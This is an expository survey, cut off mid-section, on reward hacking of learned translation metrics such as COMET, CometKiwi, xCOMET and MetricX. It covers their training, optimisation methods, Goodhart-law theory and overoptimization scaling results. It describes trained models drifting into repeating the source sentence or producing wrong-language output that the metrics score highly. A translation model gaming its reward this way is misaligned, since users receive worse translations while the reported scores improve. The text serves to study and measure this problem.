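# Reward hacking of learned translation metrics: when COMET-family scores rise and human ratings do not

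## How learned translation metrics work and how systems are tuned to them

A learned translation metric is a neural model that takes a machine translation as input and returns a number meant to predict how a human rater would score it. The best-known family began in 2020 with COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, and now includes COMET-22, CometKiwi and xCOMET. Researchers first used these metrics to compare finished systems. They now also use them to choose among candidate outputs, clean training data, and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to make high-scoring outputs more probable. A system tuned this way can score higher on the metric without producing translations that people rate higher. This problem is called reward hacking, which *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for translation, defines as exploiting flaws in a reward signal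 so that the proxy improves rather than the true goal.

In an example from *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the task was to translate an English sentence about USA Gymnastics into Chinese, and xCOMET scored the outputs against the source alone, on a scale up to 100. A Chinese output that gave its translation twice, with a stray label in between, scored 89.97. A Korean translation scored 97.90, though it would be useless to someone who needed Chinese. The same group reports that when they trained a language model on reference-free scores of this kind, the model drifted in some language directions into repeating the source sentence, an output to which such a metric can give a perfect score.

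### The human ratings

Learned metrics are trained on ratings that people gave to earlier machine translations. Most of these ratings come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers run competitions called shared tasks and collect ratings of the entries.

In direct assessment (DA), a rater gives each translation a score from 0 to 100. WMT has DA scores for 2015 to 2023 in nearly 50 language pairs, mostly from non-expert raters (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*). Some raters are harsher than others, so developers usually convert the scores to z-scores (distances from a mean, in standard deviations) before training on them. In *COMET-22*, Rei, de Souza and colleagues (2022) accept an earlier finding that DA scores from crowd workers are too noisy to measure high-performing systems. They still train on four years of DA scores because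 the better data covered only three language pairs.

That better data comes from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Professional translators mark each error in the text and give it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. A formula then computes the overall score from these marks. WMT uses the weights from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), which are 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one, and 25 for a segment too garbled to annotate. The paper omits the "critical" level found in other MQM schemes because its definition depends on context. Under the guidelines printed in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), raters set severity independently of category, and a segment's score is the average over raters, from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

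Suppose a system translates the German sentence "Der Ausschuss verschob die Abstimmung auf Donnerstag, weil zwei Mitglieder krank waren" as "The committee postponed the vote to Tuesday because two member were ill." One rater marks "Tuesday" (which should be "Thursday") as a major accuracy error and "two member" as a minor fluency error, for a penalty of 5 + 1 = 6. A second rater misses the plural error and gives a penalty of 5. The segment score is the average, 5.5. If another system gets the day right but makes five minor errors of grammar and style, its penalty is 5, so it scores about as badly as the translation with the wrong day. A metric fitted to such totals adopts the same weighting, in which one major error of meaning counts as much as five minor errors of form.

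Professional raters also disagree with one another. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement on MQM ratings of about 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, both significantly better than agreement on DA.

Error span annotation (ESA), which WMT introduced in 2024, combines the two methods. Raters mark error spans and severities as in MQM, then give an overall score from 0 to 100 themselves.

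### How COMET computes a score

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, start from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. An encoder turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers; this one got its abilities from filling in masked words in text from many languages. COMET runs the encoder separately on the source, the machine translation (the "hypothesis") and a human reference translation. It mixes the encoder's layers with learned weights, then averages the token vectors, so that each of the three texts ends up as a single vector: s, h and r. From these it builds one long input:

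x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

Here ⊙ means multiplication position by position, and the bars mean absolute difference. If h is (0.6, 0.2) and r is (0.5, 0.4) in two of the positions, the product is (0.30, 0.08) and the absolute difference is (0.1, 0.2). A small feed-forward network, the regressor, maps x to a predicted score ŷ. Training minimises the mean of (ŷ − y)², where y is the human rating. It adjusts only the regressor in the first pass, then both the regressor and the encoder.

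This procedure does not compare the two texts fact by fact. A wrong weekday lowers the score only as far as it shifts the averaged vector of the whole sentence, and only if the ratings contained enough such cases for the regressor to give that shift weight. The source also has a limited role, because its vector s enters only through the products and differences. Rei and colleagues tried adding s itself to the input of one model and saw an improvement in 8 of 18 language pairs, by an average of 0.0009 on their correlation measure. They therefore left it out, on the intuition that the reference carries the most important information.

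The original paper trained three models on different data. One learned from 173,000 post-edited segments to predict how much editing a translation needed. Another learned from 12,000 annotated segments of customer-support chat to predict MQM scores. The third learned from pairs in which DA raters had scored one translation clearly above the other. It has no regressor, and training moves the better translation closer to the source and reference than the worse one. The COMET entries in *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) keep the same general structure and include a model fitted to DA scores. These scores have remained the main training data for the COMET family.

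Because a single model covers many language pairs, it also learns how the ratings for each pair are distributed. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, retrained COMET after removing the lowest-rated quarter of the English–Chinese training data. The average score of the same English–Chinese test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.789. Removing the highest-rated quarter instead lowered it to 0.751.

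### The rest of the family, and its neighbours

CometKiwi is a quality estimation (QE) metric, meaning that it scores a translation from the source text without a reference. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, join the source and translation into one sequence before encoding, so that the encoder can relate words across the two, and pass the first token's vector to a two-layer regressor. They pretrained the model on 657,000 DA samples from 24 language pairs, with references included as extra training material, and then fine-tuned it on QE data without references. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that larger versions gained up to 10 points of rank correlation with human ratings over the 2022 model. Because CometKiwi needs no reference, it can score translations of any sentence in any quantity, which is why it is often used in training pipelines.

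COMET-22 is a weighted mix of two models. The first is a COMET regressor fitted to DA. The second also tags each word as OK or BAD, and is trained first on DA and then on MQM. The name "COMET-22" is ambiguous because many experiments, including those of Zouhar and colleagues, use only the DA regressor.

*xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) merged these lines of work into one larger model, with 3.5 or 10.7 billion parameters. The model returns a sentence score and the error spans it predicts, each with a severity. It computes an MQM-style penalty from the spans, counting 1 for each minor error, 5 for each major and 10 for each critical one, and converts a penalty e below 25 into a span-based score of (25 − e)/25. The committee sentence, with its 6 points, would score 0.76 if the model found the same two errors as the first rater. When a reference is available, the final score gives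 a weight of 2/9 to the span-based score, 1/9 to the regression score from the source alone, and 1/3 to each of the two regression scores that use the reference. The training data consisted of about a million DA samples in 36 language pairs and 176,000 MQM samples in 14. Critical errors are rare in such data, so the developers added artificial ones, for instance by replacing a translation with a random sentence.

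Google's MetricX is the metric most similar to the COMET family. Juraska and colleagues built the 2025 version by initializing an encoder with weights from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a language model made to generate text, and adding a regressor on top. They trained it first on DA ratings and then on a mixture of DA and MQM ratings, with artificial examples of added or missing content and of fluent but unrelated text. BLEURT is a learned metric that compares the translation with the reference and ignores the source. The older string-matching metrics are not trained on ratings.

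| Metric | Compares the translation with | How it arrives at a score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU, chrF | the reference | counts shared sequences of words (BLEU) or characters (chrF) |
| BLEURT | the reference | pretrained model, fitted to human ratings |
| COMET (2020) | source and reference | separate encoding, products and differences, regression |
| CometKiwi | the source | joint encoding, regression |
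| COMET-22 | source and reference | weighted mix of a DA regressor and an MQM-based tagger |
| xCOMET | source, reference or both | regression plus error spans with severities |
| MetricX-25 | the source, with or without a reference | regression onto the MQM or ESA scale |

COMET, CometKiwi and xCOMET are built on similar multilingual encoders. MetricX has a different encoder but is trained on many of the same WMT ratings. Agreement between any two of these metrics is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent metrics would be.

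### How a metric shapes a system

The simplest route is QE reranking. A translation model produces a set C of n candidate translations for a source sentence x, and the system keeps the one with the highest QE score Q:

ŷ = argmax over y ∈ C of Q(x, y)

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding puts a reference-based metric to the same use at a point where no reference exists. Each candidate serves in turn as a stand-in reference y′ for the others, and the system keeps the candidate with the best average score. With a utility metric u:

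ŷ = argmax over y ∈ C of (1/n) Σ u(x, y, y′), summed over all y′ ∈ C

The rationale for minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is that a translation similar to most of the model's probable outputs is a safe choice. MBR also needs many more metric calls than reranking. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sample 128 candidates per sentence, so reranking takes 128 calls and MBR takes 128² = 16,384.

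A made-up example with three candidates shows how much hangs on the metric. The source states that a bank closed its branch in May.

- A: "The bank closed its branch in May."
- B: "In May the bank shut its branch."
- C: "The bank shut its branch in March."

C has the wrong month, but it shares its word order with A and its verb with B. Suppose the utility metric's score depends on wording and hardly at all on the month.

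| Candidate | Scored against A | Against B | Against C | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.913 |
| B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.907 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.927 |

MBR decoding returns C, the only wrong translation of the three. If the metric subtracted a further 0.10 wherever the months differ, the means would be 0.880 for A, 0.873 for B and 0.860 for C, and MBR decoding would return A. Adding this penalty would barely change an average over a test set, but here it changes which translation the user reads.

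Reward training uses the metric while the model's parameters are still changing. Writing πθ for a translation model with parameters θ, and R for the reward, the aim is to maximise

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with y sampled from πθ(· | x)

Using metrics as rewards is older than learned metrics. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the practice back to string-overlap metrics such as BLEU, which pushed models towards disfluent text full of matching words. Metrics that assess meaning significantly reduced that problem, and it became common to use a metric as a reward once it had worked well for evaluation, as happened with BLEURT within about a year. Gehrmann also argues that metrics and reward models are nearly the same thing, since both take generated text and return a score for how good it is. To support this, the paper tests the 2022 CometKiwi on a reward-model benchmark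 that involves picking the better of two translations. On the hard English–Chinese items, CometKiwi got 86% right against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger general model, though it did much worse on translations into English (59% against 71% from German and 77% from Chinese).

Liu and colleagues use a common algorithm for this kind of training, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each source sentence the model samples a group of outputs, eight in their case, and each output k gets an advantage

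A(k) = (r(k) − group mean) / group standard deviation

where r(k) is its reward. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from where it started. The division by the standard deviation has a consequence that matters here. If four outputs score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.84, the last has an advantage of 1.73. If they score 0.800, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.804, its advantage is still 1.73. When the candidates are nearly equal, a quirk of the metric far too small to notice in evaluation can steer the update as strongly as a real difference in quality.

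Preference optimisation reaches a similar end without a reward term in the training loop. The developer samples several translations, lets the metric pick a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, and trains on the pair. Direct preference optimisation, the usual form, minimises

−log σ( β log [πθ(y⁺|x) / πref(y⁺|x)] − β log [πθ(y⁻|x) / πref(y⁻|x)] )

Here πref is the model before training, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the new model is kept close to the old one. The loss falls as y⁺ gains probability relative to y⁻. The formula uses only which translation the metric scored higher and ignores the size of the difference, so a pair with nearly equal scores counts as much as any other unless the developer discards it.

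The last route, data filtering, is the least visible. A developer scores a collection D of source–translation pairs, keeps those with Q(x, y) ≥ τ for some threshold τ, and trains on them. In a variant, the developer also generates the data. For one of their comparison models, Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned on it as though it were a human reference. Their reward combined a QE score with checks on word coverage and output language.

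These methods differ in how far they can move a system's output from what the original model would produce. Reranking and MBR decoding can only choose among the model's own samples. Reward training and preference optimisation gradually change what the model produces, and filtering training data does so indirectly. A reranker with 128 samples will rarely see a strange output that an ordinary model generates once in a million attempts. But once training has made that output slightly more likely, the model can produce it in the next round and be rewarded for it again.

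### Hacking, bias and interference

Three related terms are easy to confuse. *Metric interference* means using the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to evaluate it. Choosing outputs with CometKiwi and then reporting xCOMET is an example, regardless of how good the translations are. Kovacs and colleagues use *metric bias* for an improvement in the utility metric and related metrics that is disproportionately large compared with the actual improvement in quality. A system with metric bias may still have improved. *Reward hacking*, as used from here on, means that the optimised score rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. Kovacs and colleagues treat metric bias in MBR decoding as an instance of reward hacking, but this report separates the two in order to ask how much of a gain was real. Answering that requires human ratings or a measure with different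 weaknesses. In Kovacs and colleagues' own human evaluation, decoding with a single metric did no better than greedy decoding.

### Why correlation with raters is not enough

The usual argument for trusting a learned metric is that it agrees with human raters better than BLEU does, and the difference is large. In the COMET-22 paper, the average segment-level correlation with MQM ratings (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1) is 0.330 for COMET-22, 0.297 for CometKiwi and 0.104 for BLEU. COMET-22 ranks 74% of system pairs in the same order as the raters, compared with 53% for BLEU. These figures probably overstate COMET-22's agreement somewhat, because the developers had tuned settings of its DA regressor on the same ratings, but that tuning can't explain so large a gap.

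Decoding and training depend on a metric's scores for individual sentences, where metrics are much less accurate than they are at comparing whole systems. Errors on single sentences cancel out over a test set, but a decoder compares candidates for one sentence. Juraska and colleagues report that the primary version of MetricX-25 orders pairs of systems as raters do with an accuracy of 77 to 92%, depending on the language pair. For individual segments, its accuracy is 55 to 69%, on a measure that also gives credit for correctly predicted ties. The original COMET results are similar. In Rei and colleagues' English–German test, the best COMET model had a tau of 0.427, which means it put 71% of pairs in the right order, even though the test contained only pairs that raters had placed more than 25 points apart.

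Correlation is also an average over all outputs, so it can stay high even when the metric is wrong about the few top-scoring outputs that maximisation selects. Suppose a metric exactly scores 10,000 translations whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but gives the top score to one additional, worthless output. The correlation between metric and quality is still above 0.999, but a system that picks the highest-scoring output will always return the worthless one.

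The correlation with human ratings is measured on a limited range of outputs. WMT ratings cover what competing systems submitted, nearly all of it recognisable as attempted translation, and the metrics' training data has the same limits. Zouhar and colleagues point out that COMET was probably never trained on an empty translation with the rating of 0 it deserves, and the metric scores empty strings well above zero. This does no harm on ordinary outputs, since working systems seldom return empty strings. Competing systems also rarely submit output like the repeated source sentences in Liu and colleagues' training runs, so a metric can score it as perfect without any measurable loss of correlation.

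## Theory: what happens when an imperfect score is maximised

Suppose a system samples n translations of a sentence and keeps the one with the highest metric score. For each candidate, write

M = Q + Z

where M is the metric score, Q is the quality that careful human raters would find (higher is better) and Z is the metric's error. A candidate can come out on top because it is good or because its error happens to be generous, and usually it is some of both. On average, then, the winner has a favourable error, and the gain in M is larger than the gain in Q. The size of the gap depends on how the errors are distributed and on whether the worse translations tend to get the generous ones.

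### How much of the gain is real

Let Q and Z be independent and normally distributed among the candidates, each with mean 0. The expected quality of a candidate with score m is then

E[Q | M = m] = m × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z))

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this relation as a toy model of chatbot reward models, which are networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The fraction on the right is the share of the gain that is real, and it equals the square of the correlation between metric and quality. If that correlation is 0.5 among the candidates, a quarter of the gain in metric score is real.

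Kovacs and colleagues' decoding experiments used n = 128 samples. The largest of 128 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.59 on average. If quality and error both have variance 1, M has a standard deviation of √2, and the winner's score exceeds the average candidate's by 2.59 × √2, or about 3.67. The real share of this gain is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, so quality rises by 1.83 and the rest is error. Selection with a perfect metric would have raised quality by 2.59. The imperfect metric therefore achieves 71% of the possible improvement, but the rise in its score overstates the actual improvement by a factor of two.

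The quality gain remains about half of the score gain in a larger pool. With 1,024 candidates, the score gain grows to about 4.60 and the quality gain to about 2.30. In this model, searching more candidates always improves quality, but each additional candidate adds less.

The variances in the formula are those among candidates for one sentence, and they can differ considerably from those in a published test set. They also change as a system improves. A strong model's samples vary less in quality, but the metric's errors need not shrink with them, so the same metric can become a worse guide. If Var(Q) in the example falls from 1 to 0.25, the real share drops from 50% to 20%. The score still rises by 2.90, but quality rises by only 0.58.

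Errors may also correlate with quality. For normal variables with covariance c between quality and error, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the real share as

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c), where a = Var(Q) and b = Var(Z)

With c = 0 this is the earlier formula. With c = −b the share is 1, which happens when the metric's only error is to pull scores towards the average. A regressor fitted by least squares, such as COMET's, comes close to this on its own training data, because the prediction that minimises squared error is the expected rating. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, treats this kind of overstatement as the easiest to overcome, because a Bayesian estimate corrects it.

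If the correction shrinks every score by the same factor, the ranking does not change, so the user gets the same translation with a more accurate score. Good calibration on WMT ratings does not guarantee good calibration on 128 samples from one model for one sentence.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Extreme values are still rare, but much less rare than under a normal distribution, which changes how a very high score should be interpreted.

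A candidate can reach M = 6 with quality 3 and error 3, or with average quality (0) and error 6. If quality and error are both standard normal, the first combination is about 8,100 times as probable as the second. If instead the density of large errors falls with the fourth power of their size, an error of 6 is one sixteenth as probable as an error of 3. A quality of 3 is still only one ninetieth as probable as a quality of 0, so the second combination is 5.6 times as probable as the first.

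El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out what happens to expected quality as selection becomes stricter, for several distributions of independent error:

| Quality | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| normal | normal | quality keeps rising, though the metric becomes very slowly less informative among the top scorers |
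| uniform between 0 and 1 | exponential | quality rises, then stays level |
| uniform between 0 and 1 | power law | quality rises, then falls back to where it was without selection |

For power-law errors, one proposed rule of thumb is that keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal. At ρ = 0.9, that means keeping at least about half of them. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and best-of-128 keeps the top 0.8%. Learned metrics are nowhere near that accurate, so if their errors followed a power law, ordinary reranking would already be too aggressive.

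Training has a similar weakness. Developers usually penalise Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the original's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed. Some models then reach an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence while being no better than the original, because a tiny rise in the probability of an extremely high-scoring output is enough. When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty raises quality without limit.

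Kwa and colleagues also examined two open chatbot reward models by sampling tens of thousands of texts and searching for token sequences with extreme rewards. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed too. The researchers add that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality.

Neither group examined translation metrics. A metric such as xCOMET has a maximum score, so its errors cannot be unlimited, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But translation quality also has a maximum, and the limit on the score gives no protection if bad outputs, such as a repeated source sentence, can score as high as a perfect translation.

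### An overstated gain is not a fall in quality

If a metric's error is independent of translation quality, choosing the highest-scoring candidate is on average no worse than choosing one at random, however heavy the tails of the error distribution, because a better translation is at least as likely to score highest as a worse one. The gain in quality may still be smaller than the gain in score, and may shrink to nothing.

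Quality can fall below its starting point only if the metric errs in favour of worse translations. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's expression, the share becomes negative when c < −a. Their result excludes this case because it assumes that quality varies more than error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme version in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have the heaviest tails for the worst outputs. Stricter selection then drives expected quality down without limit. A milder version is plausible for translation metrics on the kinds of output missing from the WMT ratings.

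All the gains above are relative to the average sample, but practitioners usually compare with greedy decoding, which may be well above that average. If the greedy translation in the 128-candidate example were 2.0 better than the average sample, reranking, with its real gain of 1.83, would be slightly worse than greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues found that decoding with a single metric did no better than greedy decoding, but the metric may still have picked better-than-average samples.

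### A two-feature illustration

The numbers in this example are invented to show a mechanism. Each candidate has a fluency F and an accuracy A, both with variance 1 among the candidates for a sentence, and r is the correlation between them. The metric gives most weight to fluency and the raters give most weight to accuracy:

M = 1.0F + 0.3A

Q = 0.3F + 1.0A

The covariance of the two scores is

Cov(M, Q) = 0.3 + 0.3 + (1 + 0.09)r = 0.6 + 1.09r

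If this is positive, choosing the highest M raises the expected human score. It reaches zero at r = −0.6/1.09, or about −0.55. Below that, choosing by the metric lowers the human score. With normal distributions and 128 candidates, the average changes relative to a random candidate are:

| r | Metric score | Fluency | Accuracy | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +2.71 | +2.48 | +0.75 | +1.49 |
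| −0.30 | +2.47 | +2.47 | 0.00 | +0.74 |
| −0.55 | +2.26 | +2.48 | −0.74 | 0.00 |
| −0.70 | +2.12 | +2.50 | −1.27 | −0.52 |

The metric gives accuracy a positive weight in every row, but accuracy still falls in the last two because the more fluent candidates there are less accurate and the metric gives fluency more weight. The fluency gain is nearly the same in every row, so someone who read only the target text would see about the same improvement each time.

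A negative r is plausible. One candidate may follow an awkward source closely and keep every detail, while another reads smoothly because it dropped a clause. Measurements are needed to show whether accuracy and fluency trade off as strongly as r = −0.55 in real candidate pools.

Such a metric can still agree well with raters overall, because some sentences are easy and all their translations tend to be both fluent and accurate. We can represent this by adding to both features a term D with variance 1 that is the same for every candidate for a given sentence. Both M and Q then gain 1.3D, which adds 1.3² = 1.69 to their covariance and to each of their variances. With r = −0.70, the covariance over all sentences is 1.69 − 0.16 = 1.53 and each variance is 1.69 + 0.67 = 2.36, so the overall correlation is 1.53/2.36 ≈ 0.65.

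Within each sentence's pool, however, the correlation is −0.24. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The metric would look respectable in a validation study that pooled all the sentences, but a decoder only compares translations of one sentence, where D cancels out. D also cancels out in GRPO, because it subtracts the group's mean reward. Testing whether a metric is safe to select with therefore requires correlating its scores with human ratings among candidates for the same source.

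### Goodhart's law and its variants

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

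Regressional Goodhart is the selection on error derived above. Whenever proxy and goal correlate imperfectly, picking the highest proxy score also favours error that raises the score. Gao and colleagues note that under their normal-distribution model this mechanism never makes quality fall as the proxy rises. When they saw quality fall in experiments, they concluded that another mechanism also contributed.

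Gao and colleagues suspected that the main cause was extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves outputs out of the range where the proxy was a good guide. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers always win, which keeps rewarding extra length after it stops helping. In translation, the equivalent outputs are the empty strings and copied source sentences already mentioned.

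In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. Suppose strong systems produced most of the fluent translations in the rating data, and those translations were also accurate. A metric could then learn to treat fluency as a sign of accuracy, and making a mistranslation more fluent would raise its score without correcting the error. System strength is the common cause here, as the term D is in the two-feature example.

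Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that games the proxy to serve its own goals. Gao and colleagues did not expect the models they trained to do this. The closest case in translation would be a developer who tunes a competition entry to the metric used for ranking.

More reliable ratings reduce regressional error, and averaging several metrics reduces the errors they do not share. Neither helps much with kinds of output that are missing from every metric's training ratings.

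### When a proxy counts as hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. A policy, in their terms, is any rule for producing outputs, such as a translation model, and J(π) is the expected reward of policy π. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

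Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy improves the first and worsens the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs are rare when policies may choose their outputs at random, in any proportions. The two rewards must then rank all policies identically, or one of them must be constant.

A proxy can fail this test even when it ranks every output correctly. Suppose raters score three translations at 0, 0.6 and 1, and the metric scores them at 0, 0.4 and 1. One system always returns the middle translation, and another returns the best or the worst with equal probability. Switching from the first system to the second raises the average metric score from 0.4 to 0.5 but lowers the average human score from 0.6 to 0.5.

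With a finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner would prefer. Their informal rule is that a reward can safely leave things out only if they matter less in total than any single thing it includes. A translation metric that largely overlooks numbers or negation fails this condition, since one missing "not" can matter more than several improvements in style.

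Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is strict by design. A proxy counts as hackable if some change that improves its score could lower the true reward, whether or not an actual optimiser would find that change. In the three-translation example, an optimiser that fully maximised the metric would return the best translation. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a narrower definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for proxies that correlate with the true reward on a reference policy's outputs. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

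The two-feature metric with r = −0.70 meets this narrower definition because its overall correlation is 0.65 and maximising it leaves quality below the starting point. The metric with independent normal error does not meet it, because maximising that metric only raises quality. A system whose quality rises and then loses part of the gain would not meet it either, although Skalse and colleagues' definition covers that case.

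### Measured curves for reward models

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimisation proceeds. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

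The gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept going up. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these formulas fit the gold score R:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues interpret α as the effect of regressional Goodhart, which flattens the initial climb, and attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, which eventually turns the curve down. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

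For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.86 at n = 128, so d, its square root, is 1.96. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates, and returns to zero at d = 5, which takes roughly 200 billion. Sampling alone therefore rarely goes far enough to erase the gain. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and in Gao and colleagues' runs KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. It also needed much more KL than best-of-n to make the same progress, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

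More training data for the proxy improved the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The main limitation is that the experiments measure the gap between two reward models, but not the gap between the gold model and people.

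*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct preference optimisation and related methods, which do not use a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score in these experiments. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

How far one can safely optimise should depend on how much data the proxy learned from, and Gao and colleagues found no clean law for that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model answers as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and show that a KL budget K and a set of L comparisons limit the gain in true reward to roughly

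σ √(2 × min{K, log(pL)})

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K explains why quality at first grows with the square root of KL. At n = 128 it gives a ceiling of 2.78σ, not far above the 2.59σ that a perfect metric achieves. The part with L means that optimisation beyond K ≈ log(pL) has no information left to draw on and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

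Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and pools of 8,192 answers. For their smallest proxy, √(log L) explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gold score, against 99.0% for log L, 80.3% for √L and 57.1% for L. Only the results for larger proxies supported √(log L) over log L. Under both formulas, returns diminish steeply. If something similar holds for translation, doubling the 657,000 ratings used to pretrain CometKiwi would raise the attainable gain by a few per cent. This extrapolation is loose because those ratings are scores of single translations, not comparisons.

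### What translation shares with chatbots, and what it does not

The selection argument applies to scores for any kind of text. This fits Gehrmann's view that metrics and reward models are the same kind of object, and the flaws his survey collects occur in both. Chatbot reward models can favour long or confident-sounding answers and reward style over content, much as a translation metric might overvalue fluency. Gehrmann also observes that metrics are often poorly calibrated and that benchmarks for reward models seldom check calibration, although training depends on score differences between individual outputs.

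A translation metric has only one task, whereas a chatbot reward model has to cover many and also encode one organisation's policies, such as which requests to refuse. The source text largely determines what a correct translation must mean, so an independent check on accuracy is much easier to design than a check on whether a chatbot's answer was helpful. Translation metrics can also often use a human reference, but one is usually unavailable when training with a reward on new text, and Gehrmann notes that evaluation without a reference still lags behind.

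Translation is worse off in another respect, because COMET-family metrics were trained on ratings of other systems' outputs, often several years old, while Gao and colleagues' proxies were trained on comparisons between outputs of the model they would then steer. A new translation model's outputs may therefore differ from the metric's training data from the start. Chatbot developers can also collect new judgements during training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds βd log k to the final gold score. This corrects the extremal part of the problem but not the regressional part. For a public translation metric, each new round would require new professional ratings and a new release.

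Gehrmann concludes that the two fields should share methods but not merge, because a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure and a few dominant benchmarks could determine how everyone optimises. Metric interference already exposes translation research to that risk.

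## Direct tests of what the metrics respond to

Correlation with human ratings reveals little about which translations a metric scores wrongly. Direct tests reveal more by changing one property of the metric's input, keeping the rest the same, and recording how much the score changes. If the score barely changes when the meaning changes, or changes a lot when the meaning stays the same, optimisation might amplify the error.

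### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR decoding to search for errors that metrics barely penalise. Random samples from a translation model contain many mistakes that are rare in finished translations. Mistakes that are still common in the samples a metric scores highest probably have little effect on its score. They trained a German–English and an English–German model, drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 test sentences per direction, and compared the samples selected using different metrics.

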